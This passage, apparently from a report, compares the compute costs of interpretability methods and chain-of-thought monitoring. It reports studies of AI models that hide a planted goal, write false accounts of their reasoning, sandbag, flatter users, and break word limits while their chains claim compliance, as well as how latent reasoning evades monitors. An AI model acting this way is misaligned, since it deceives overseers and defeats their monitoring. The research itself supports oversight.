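A program can instead fetch the nonzero weights one by one, but then it can't use the tensor cores. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. OpenAI's team found that skipping the zeros was faster once fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero, but the speedup was far below the thousandfold saving expected from the operation count. They also tried a compromise that Nvidia's chips support, in which at least two of every four neighbouring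 weights are zero. This can double the speed in theory, but the gain was usually smaller in practice.

Training adds further difficulties because the program calculates an update for every weight, including those at zero, to decide which to keep. The standard optimiser also stores running averages for all of them. The early part of training is dense anyway, because the limit tightens gradually.

Some of this inefficiency comes from engineering work that hasn't been done. The team decided against rebuilding its software around sparse calculations because that would have slowed the research, and it expects considerable improvements. But it doesn't expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones, even on purpose-built chips. A chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit needs room for wiring, which leaves less room for the arithmetic units.

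### Wider models and the limit on scaling

Making a model sparser at a fixed size shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions, which moves it along the Pareto frontier. Widening the model shifts the frontier itself. When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights but held the number of nonzero weights constant, the model's predictions improved and its circuits shrank. A wider model spreads the same number of connections across more neurons, so each neuron can specialise more. Longer training helped less because it improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

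Wider models need more memory and computation because even the weights that are zero use both. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 20 million nonzero weights has 20 billion weights to store and update during training. The team struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

Less extreme sparsity is easier to scale. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in mathematical proofs. Depending on the model, between 25% and 90% of the weights were zero, so even the sparsest had roughly 40 million nonzero weights. The researchers used the model with 75% zeros for most of their circuit diagrams, as a compromise between size and readability. Its neurons still have hundreds of times as many connections as those in a model of the same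 width where only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. Success at this level of sparsity is therefore weak evidence that anyone could read a large model by hand.

OpenAI's researchers would like to train interpretable models that reach the level of GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, and look for mechanisms that larger dense models share. They don't propose to build leading models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them writes that having to train a new model is a downside they accept in return for clean circuits.

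### Bridges to an existing dense model

A developer could avoid the recurring cost by giving users a dense model and studying a sparse companion. Gao and colleagues trained such companions with "bridges", small translators between the two models' activations, placed before each attention step and each block of neurons. Training pushes translated activations to match the real ones, and pushes calculations that start in one model and finish in the other to give the dense model's prediction.

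The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model. They found the channel in the sparse companion that distinguished single from double quotation marks, changed its value from "double" to "single", and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less sharply.

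These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same things in corresponding places. They cover only two signals, which the researchers picked by hand, so they are far from a complete explanation of the dense model. Training a companion on everything a leading model can do would also be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on text involving a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

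*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix of a finished dense model as the product of two sparse matrices and traces circuits through those, without a companion model. In comparisons on single matrices, this took less than 1% of the data that rival methods needed for an equally faithful copy. The paper replaces all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2, after some further tuning, but only one matrix in a model with 27 billion weights. The copy is approximate, and errors build up as the method replaces more matrices.

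### Cheaper designs

Other designs leave the weights dense and change which neurons are active. In 2022, a team at Anthropic introduced an early example, softmax linear units. These multiply each neuron's activation by a fraction that is close to 1 for the strongest neuron and close to 0 for much weaker ones. With two neurons, activations of 4 and 1 become about 3.8 and 0.05. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, more neurons then responded to a single concept, and the model predicted text as well as before. But the weak activations only shrink, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that a neuron's other meanings can remain hidden in them.

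Korznikov and colleagues set the weak activations to exactly zero. Each block of their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active pass on a signal. To score a neuron, a language model reads the passages that activate it most, writes a description, and uses the description to guess which of 20 new passages will activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% by chance.

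The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons per block. Because the sparse model has to calculate all 8,192 activations before choosing 8, its blocks take four to eight times as many operations, depending on whether the program skips the silent neurons afterwards. From 35 small models, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} \propto M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width of a block relative to the rest of the model and $K$ the number of active neurons. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the blocks 2.3 times wider brings it back down. That is a far lower price than OpenAI's, but it buys something different. The neurons have reliable labels, while dense weights still connect them and attention remains as hard to follow as before. The models also learned only from short children's stories.

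*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes a design that selects a tiny fraction of many simple neurons for each token and removes the usual nonlinear step from them. The paper reports that, at several compute budgets, this design predicted text better than ordinary models using the same number of operations, and that its parts were easier to interpret. If the result holds for large models, the safety tax for this kind of interpretability would be negative when measured in operations. It might still be positive when measured in running time, because selecting scattered neurons causes the same memory problem as selecting scattered weights.

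Concept-based language models add a concept module near the end of the calculation, as in the equal-compute comparison described earlier. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, took this approach with Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. In general, the network converts its activations into scores for concepts and uses those scores to choose the next token. If a model drafting a letter produces a legal threat, a developer could check whether a concept such as "legal language" contributed, and reduce its influence. Because such a module can stay dense and makes up little of a large model, the extra compute it needs is likely to be small compared with OpenAI's factor of 100 or more.

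Concept scores show which labelled concepts made a word more likely, but unlike a circuit, they do not show how the model computed them. The layers that produce the scores are as hard to interpret as those of any dense model. A label may also be incomplete, because training encourages its score to carry any information that helps predict the next token, even if it is unrelated to the label. In the bracket task, a concept model might give "nested list" a low score and close the list wrongly. The developer would see that the score was too low, but would need something like OpenAI's circuit to learn that the length of the list had caused it.

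## Interpreting a language model after it has been trained

To get sparse weights or a concept module, a developer usually has to train a new language model. The developer can instead leave an ordinary dense model unchanged and train a second network to translate its activations into something people can read. Users keep the efficient model, and the developer pays separately to explain it. Training the second network costs far less than training a model like OpenAI's sparse ones, but the explanations are incomplete. On one practical safety task, a much simpler tool worked better.

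### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually translate a language model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. This method is based on the assumption that the model's signals, called features, overlap (are "in superposition") and that only a few are present at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses its concept of relativity in a question about Einstein, but probably not in a text about omelettes.

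Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper on the same project, define the autoencoder by two equations:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training works as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations $x$ at one place in the network.
2. Encode them. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ turn $x$ into a reading for each feature. There are many more features than neurons.
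3. Set most readings to zero. Here $\sigma$ removes every reading below a threshold, which the autoencoder learns separately for each feature.
4. Decode. Each feature has a direction, stored as a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its reading, and the constants $b_{\text{dec}}$ gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
5. Adjust the weights and thresholds to lower the loss, and repeat.

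The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active features, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. The CORELS score for rule lists has the same form.

In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represent French in the direction (1, 0), code in (−0.5, 0.87) and dates in (−0.5, −0.87). A French passage produces the activations (0.9, 0.1). If the encoder uses the same three directions, its readings are 0.9 for French, −0.36 for code and −0.54 for dates. With a threshold of 0.3, only French remains, and the decoder returns (0.9, 0). An encoder with different weights could also activate the code feature slightly, which would let the decoder reproduce the activations almost exactly.

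| Active features | Squared error | Loss with $\lambda = 0.05$ | Loss with $\lambda = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| French 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| French 0.96, code 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Training favours the simpler account of the passage under the higher penalty and the more exact account, which includes code that may not be there, under the lower one.

The autoencoder learns features without a predefined list, so researchers find out what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it. One feature in Google DeepMind's open model Gemma 2 responds to idioms, for example on the word "socks" in "knock their socks off".

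Labels for features can be too broad. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automatic scoring method gave a high score to the broader explanation that it responds to "stop". They also point out that a low loss does not guarantee insight. An autoencoder of unlimited size could have a separate feature for every possible activation, which would make its reconstructions perfect and extremely sparse but explain nothing.

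### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the network, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input, again using only a few active features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that if researchers hold attention fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features become linear, so they can calculate how much each feature contributes to a later one.

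Researchers at Anthropic use these contributions to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a particular prompt to its output. *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They replaced the model's neurons with a transcoder that has 30 million features and spans all the layers.

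One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

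The test was necessary because the graph describes the transcoder's calculation, which only approximates the model's. The transcoder also reuses the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Where its output differs from the model's, the researchers add an "error node" to make up the difference, and nobody can interpret these nodes. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some indirect routes in a graph may not exist in the model.

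### Compute, storage and working hours

Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope, a suite of sparse autoencoders, for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and for selected layers of a third with 27 billion. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The work took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. That is about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-weight model, and a smaller share of the total for all three Gemma 2 models.

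Storage was a bigger problem than these percentages suggest. Recording the activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 100 tebibytes (one tebibyte is roughly 1.1 terabytes), and the whole project filled about 20,000 tebibytes. The team kept the recordings because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as generating them again.

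A new generation of models needs new autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights, required about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the first suite. Its autoencoders and transcoders have more than a trillion weights in total. For each layer, a table in McDougall and colleagues' paper lists three places to read activations, two feature counts and two levels of sparsity, which makes at least 12 autoencoders. Each also has a version for the chat-tuned model. The researchers saved some work on these versions by starting from the pretrained model's autoencoders instead of from scratch.

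Tools that span many layers are harder to scale. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the number of operations unless the software skips inactive features. Anthropic uses transcoders that cover all layers at once for its graphs. Google DeepMind trained this type only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

None of this slows down the language model, because researchers can run the autoencoders separately on whichever texts they want to study. Running them on every query would take a lot of computation. For the earlier model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, encoding one token into 131,072 features takes about 1.1 billion operations per layer, or 34 billion across all layers. This is twice as many as the model needs to produce the token.

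OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4 shows roughly how much an autoencoder misses. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose, and it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

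This measures how much useful information the features leave out at one layer. It isn't a safety tax in the usual sense, because users never receive the altered version. A more common measure gives even a poor reconstruction a high score, because it compares the damage from substituting the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero, which ruins the model. By that measure, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss.

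Larger autoencoders reconstruct activations better, up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this trend and got a much better fit when they included a minimum error that no increase in size removes. They suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy.

People then have to interpret the results. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for one prompt, even if the prompt has only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If every attempt takes three hours, one satisfying account takes 12 hours on average. At a hypothetical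 \$100 an hour, that costs \$1,200, or 120,000 times the price of the one-cent query in the earlier example. A developer can afford this for a few hundred important prompts but not for a day's traffic.

### What researchers have found with these tools

In the experiment most relevant to safety, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to have a hidden goal. The model learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. It tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but with the interpretability tools, the researchers found features for satisfying the graders' biases. Anthropic presents the case as a sign of what its methods might do "with future refinement". The researchers had planted the goal, so the case is weaker evidence about goals that arise by accident.

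Attribution graphs have also revealed cases where a model's explanation of its reasoning was false. When Anthropic gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, the model sometimes wrote out ordinary-looking steps, but its features showed that it had worked backward from the hinted answer to find steps that would lead to it. For a cosine it could not easily compute, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one.

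The researchers studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets, expecting to show that it does not plan ahead, but they found evidence that it does. In one poem, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

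Other groups can benefit from the initial expense. Google DeepMind releases its autoencoders for free, and credits the first suite with enabling research on false statements by models, on secret information that models have learned, and on training safer models. Anthropic (2025) later released free software for drawing attribution graphs of popular open models.

Even so, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the tools would miss such a goal.

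### Simple probes did better at detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared autoencoders with linear probes on the practical task of recognising harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. The linear probes did better and needed little compute, although a classifier based on readable features might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, since a feature for violence should respond to any wording. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

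A probe for a layer of width 4,096 needs about 8,000 operations per token. The autoencoder in the earlier calculation needs 131,072 times as many, because it computes a value for every feature rather than a single value for harm. Developers therefore prefer probes for filters that run on live conversations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines other uses of autoencoders, including finding misleading correlations in data and spotting poor-quality datasets. Simple methods without autoencoders achieved results similar to those that had at first seemed promising with them. The researchers do not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

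One possible reason for these disappointments is that autoencoders often find the wrong features. This is hard to check in a real language model because nobody knows the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues therefore made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In the conference version of the paper, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may differ from the artificial ones, but the result shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are real.

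A probe can't replace an autoencoder in every investigation, because researchers can't train a probe unless they know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. Researchers who expected the model not to plan would not have trained a probe for planned rhymes. It makes sense to use autoencoders to search for unexpected mechanisms and probes to detect known ones. McDougall and colleagues' paper reflects a similar change in priorities at Google DeepMind. They are less interested in designing new autoencoders than in using existing ones to investigate strange behaviour, and they list comparisons with simple methods among the open problems.

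### The argument from incompressibility

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that better tools will not solve the underlying problem, which is that an advanced model is too complex to summarize briefly. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a paragraph, so the explanation must be at least a billion times smaller than the model. The article argues that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same thing, and that they need the large one because the task has no short description. It quotes neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

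A summary must therefore leave things out, and according to the article, it is likely to omit the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. In a 2023 DeepMind study that supports this concern, researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts performed worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

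The argument is a convincing objection to explaining a whole model in terms one person could grasp, but a weaker objection to explaining a single behaviour. Much of a language model's size presumably goes towards facts and skills that are irrelevant to a given question, and an investigator can ignore them. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a circuit of fewer than 20 autoencoder features that was 95% faithful to the model on one task. The researchers understood the circuit well enough to write prompts that made the model fail. This directly answers the claim that short explanations miss unusual cases, although the task was simple and the remaining 5% could still matter.

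How much of a model needs to be explained depends on what someone wants to prove. Finding one feature that represents a hidden goal is good evidence that the model has that goal, even if the rest of the network is unexplained. Showing that a model has no hidden goal would require explaining everything that could contain one, including the error nodes, and the argument from incompressibility applies in full to that task.

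AI Frontiers recommends studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons, as psychologists study behaviour without tracing every brain cell. The author, who works on such methods, describes the returns from interpretability so far as "roughly nonexistent". That assessment was too harsh even in May 2025, given the hidden-goal experiment. However, the results with linear probes support the recommendation to study broad patterns.

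### Retrofitting compared with building in

Interpreting a language model after training takes far less extra computation than making it weight-sparse. Gemma Scope added about 15% to the training compute of one model, so $a$ in the earlier formula was about 0.15, and $b$ is zero for every query that nobody investigates. For OpenAI's weight-sparse models, both are between 99 and 999. Interpretation after training also works on models that people already use, whereas the weight-sparse models have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights.

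The sparse models do not save human effort either. OpenAI's researchers spent about a day on each circuit they worked out by hand, compared with a few hours for an attribution graph. The resulting explanation was more reliable because the connections they traced belonged to the model itself, not to an approximation of it. Doubts about pruning apply to these circuits too, but researchers can check the circuits against the model's weights.

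A fair comparison would measure how much compute each method needs to reach the same level of explanation, just as performance comparisons measure the compute needed to reach equal capability. Nobody has made that comparison. If the minimum error in OpenAI's curves is real, present-day autoencoders cannot match the completeness of a sparse model, however much compute they use. For a developer who wants to know why a capable model gave a particular answer, interpreting the model after training is still the better choice, since no sparse model can yet give answers of that quality.

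## Written reasoning against cheaper hidden reasoning

Many recent language models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Anyone can read this text, whereas interpreting a model's activations takes special tools and hours of work. Developers can check the chain for signs of cheating or bias without training a second network to translate it. But the chain can take far more computation than the answer, so developers have good reason to shorten it or replace it with hidden calculations.

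### Why the text is both an expense and a window

Every token in the chain requires another pass through the model's layers. For the earlier model with 8 billion weights, a chain of 5,000 tokens takes about 83 trillion operations. A 50-token answer after it takes less than 1 trillion, so the chain accounts for about 99% of the computation in generating the reply. The model generates the tokens one after another, so with every query the user waits and the chip draws power until the chain is finished.

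The chain of thought is informative partly because a single pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps the model can take. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives another reason. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which makes attempts at a problem more likely if they earned high rewards. This favours chains that help the model reach a good answer, so these chains tend to contain thinking that the model uses.

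A chain can still be incomplete or false, as when Claude wrote that it had done a calculation but Anthropic's researchers found no trace of it. But an incomplete chain may be good enough. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. An observer who knows this fact can still follow the working. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, therefore measure monitorability, which they define as how well an observer can predict the model's behaviour from the chain, rather than how completely the chain records the computation.

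### Penalties on length

One way to reduce the expense is to reward short chains during reinforcement learning. In a simple version, the reward for an attempt is

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} - \lambda T$$

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $T$ is the number of tokens in the chain, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each token. Suppose a model can reason in a detailed style, which takes 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, or in a brief style, which takes 800 tokens and is right 85% of the time.

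| Style | Average reward with $\lambda = 0.00002$ | Average reward with $\lambda = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.860 | 0.70 |
| Brief | 0.834 | 0.77 |

Under the higher penalty, training favours the brief style, which gives up five points of accuracy to save 60% of the tokens.

The length penalty applies equally to all tokens, so it discourages both needless repetition and remarks such as "the user seems to be hoping for a yes", which may not improve the answer but would show an observer what influenced it. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the pressures that could make chains of thought harder to monitor, because such limits give models an incentive to reason less.

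### CODI: feeding hidden states back into the model

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its final layer's activations, often thousands of numbers, directly into the next pass instead of first reducing them to a single token. Each of these hidden states can carry more information than a token, so the model needs fewer passes, but it leaves no text for an observer to read.

Hidden states are difficult to train because there are no correct examples to imitate. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, got around this by training one model to reason in both ways and to transfer what it learned from writing to its hidden states. They used school-level maths problems with short written solutions. Training works as follows:

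1. In the role of teacher, the model reads the question and learns to write the solution and the answer.
2. In the role of student, the same model reads only the question. A small added network adapts the final layer's activations for use as the next input. The model repeats this until it has produced six hidden states.
3. The student then writes the answer, and training penalises any error in it.
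4. Teacher and student both write "The answer is:" before the answer. Training compares their activations at the colon and moves the student's closer to the teacher's.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

where $h^l$ is the activation at the colon in layer $l$, $M$ is the number of layers, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each part. The colon is a good place to compare because by then the teacher's attention has gathered information from the written steps. When the researchers left out the comparison, the accuracy of a model based on GPT-2 fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. A model that answered without any reasoning scored 19.1%. They also had to delete the last written step from the teacher's examples, since the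 teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it.

After training, only the student runs. In a model of about 1 billion weights, hidden reasoning took an average of 0.27 seconds per problem, compared with 0.73 seconds for written equations and 1.62 seconds for full sentences. If the chip draws constant power, energy use falls in the same proportion. Accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written equations, so this model lost capability as well as readability in exchange for speed. With GPT-2, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

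Shen and colleagues could recover some of the reasoning by converting each hidden state into the words closest to it. When the model solved a problem correctly, the top five candidates included the expected intermediate result 97.1% of the time for one-step problems, but only 75.0% for three-step problems. These figures may make the method look better than it is in practice, because they leave out wrong answers, which is when a developer would most want to see the reasoning.

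### SIM-CoT: tying each hidden state to a written step

More hidden states should allow longer reasoning, but they can also make training fail. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) gradually added hidden states to a model trained with Coconut, an earlier method. Accuracy generally rose up to the fourth hidden state, then fell to 12.5% with the fifth. In the failed model, the hidden states had become nearly identical. They mostly represented numbers and had lost almost all information about operations, such as whether to add or subtract. The researchers attribute this to training that checked the final answer but did not assign a particular step to each hidden state.

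SIM-CoT makes that assignment with a second network, called a decoder. One problem asks how long John will take to write three books of 400 pages each at 20 pages a day. The written steps are 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60. Training works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and produces one hidden state for each step.
2. The decoder receives the first hidden state alone and tries to write "3 × 400 = 1,200". It then receives the second alone and tries to write "1,200 ÷ 20 = 60".
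3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, which pushes the model to store each step in its own hidden state.
4. Meanwhile, the model also learns to give the answer, 60.

If $z_k$ is the $k$-th hidden state and $s_k$ the $k$-th written step, the decoder's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(s_k \mid z_k)$$

and training minimises a weighted sum of this and the loss on the answer. The developer then removes the decoder, so it adds nothing to the cost of a query. A developer who keeps a copy can use it to translate hidden states into text, and pays only for the queries that someone inspects.

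Wei and colleagues also added this decoder to CODI. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved in GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions.

| Model | No reasoning | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 28.8 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 38.3 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
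| Llama, 8 billion weights | 39.5 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

SIM-CoT improved every model, but on GSM8K hidden reasoning was still less accurate than written reasoning, by 2.3 points with 1 billion weights and 7.6 points with 8 billion. There is no sign that this gap disappears as models grow. On three other sets of maths problems, the largest model did slightly better with hidden reasoning, averaging 65.2% compared with 62.6% for written reasoning.

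The written chains in these experiments averaged only about 25 tokens, because the researchers had stripped them down to equations. Chains in current reasoning models can run to thousands of tokens. Replacing chains that long with a few hidden states might save far more time, or the hidden states might not be able to hold that much reasoning.

### Scoring what an observer can predict

The observer in monitorability research is usually another language model, called a monitor. It reads the chain of thought and predicts, for instance, whether the model relied on a hint. The score that Guan and colleagues use, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also adopts, is

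$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

Suppose a model relied on a hint in 100 transcripts and did not in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and wrongly flags 10 of the second scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A monitor that flips a coin scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and one that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that classifies 99% of each group correctly scores 0.98.

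A monitor that flags 99% of conversations with misbehaviour and 1% of those without it would still leave a lot of checking to do when misbehaviour is rare. If misbehaviour occurs in 100 of a million conversations, the monitor flags 99 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 others.

OpenAI built a suite of 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them, of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the input, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect why the model's behaviour changed.
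- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify the one the model used.
- Outcome-property evaluations use outputs with a property that researchers can check independently, such as code that cheats on its tests, and ask the monitor to predict it.

The intervention evaluations need a correction because a model may give the hinted answer without relying on the hint. Suppose a model gives that answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% of the time without it. When the hint is present, it then accounts for 60 of every 80 hinted answers, or 75%, so the monitor needs to flag only 75% of them for a perfect score. If it flags 60% of them, its corrected true positive rate is $0.60/0.75 = 0.8$.

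Chance can distort these scores when an intervention has little effect. In one training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and was getting some answers wrong by mistake, so the monitor was losing points for not detecting sandbagging that had not happened. They now use 60% of the samples for each problem to decide whether the intervention has a real effect, and the rest to calculate the score.

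OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and that monitorability improved as models reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and final answers. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect that a model is trying to please the user.

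A long chain of thought is of little use if it leaves out what determined the output. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their chains were mainly about how to stay within it. Across three such tasks, a monitor read the chains to distinguish these models from correctly trained ones. It scored 0.17 on average, below the 0.25 that a coin flip would score.

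As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt use another language model to infer from training samples what the reward favours, then add its description to the prompt during further training. The models began to mention the real aim in their chains of thought, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. Most of the extra computation happens during training, so in principle the remedy need not add much to each later query.

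### The monitorability tax

Longer chains of thought reveal more but take more compute, so a developer has to decide how much extra compute to spend on monitorability. To study this trade-off, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that scored equally well on capability tests.

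A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A large model does more computation in each pass, so it can do more of its reasoning in activations and less in text. The small model needed more inference compute in total, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

In a hypothetical case, a model with 100 billion weights writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, which takes about 200 trillion operations, excluding attention. A model with 20 billion weights needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well, or 320 trillion operations. The tax is 60% more compute per query, so $b = 0.6$ in the earlier formula.

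A developer willing to use 320 trillion operations could instead let the large model write 1,600 tokens, which would probably make it more capable than the small one. OpenAI also calls this difference in capability a "monitorability tax" and describes it as small in exchange for much better monitorability. The term therefore covers both comparisons described earlier, at equal capability and at equal compute.

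Neither use includes the cost of training. A developer who plans for monitorability from the start can save money by training only the small model, but one who already owns the large model pays for both. The comparison also leaves out how long users wait. OpenAI trained each model once, so chance may have affected the results. The medium-sized model did not fit the trend. The capability tests closely resembled the training tasks, so a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

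Developers can also get more information from a model they already use by asking it follow-up questions. OpenAI asked, for example, whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought as well as the old one. This improved monitorability, especially when the original chain was short, and the new chains were more informative than the model's direct answers. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. Developers can limit the extra computation by asking such questions only in suspicious cases.

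### Monitoring a model without readable reasoning

If longer text helps a monitor, replacing the text with hidden states might make monitoring much harder. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested this with versions of a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, on GSM8K and on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

| Form of reasoning | GSM8K accuracy (%) | ECQA accuracy (%) |
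|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| Written | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| CODI | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1 | 64.4 |

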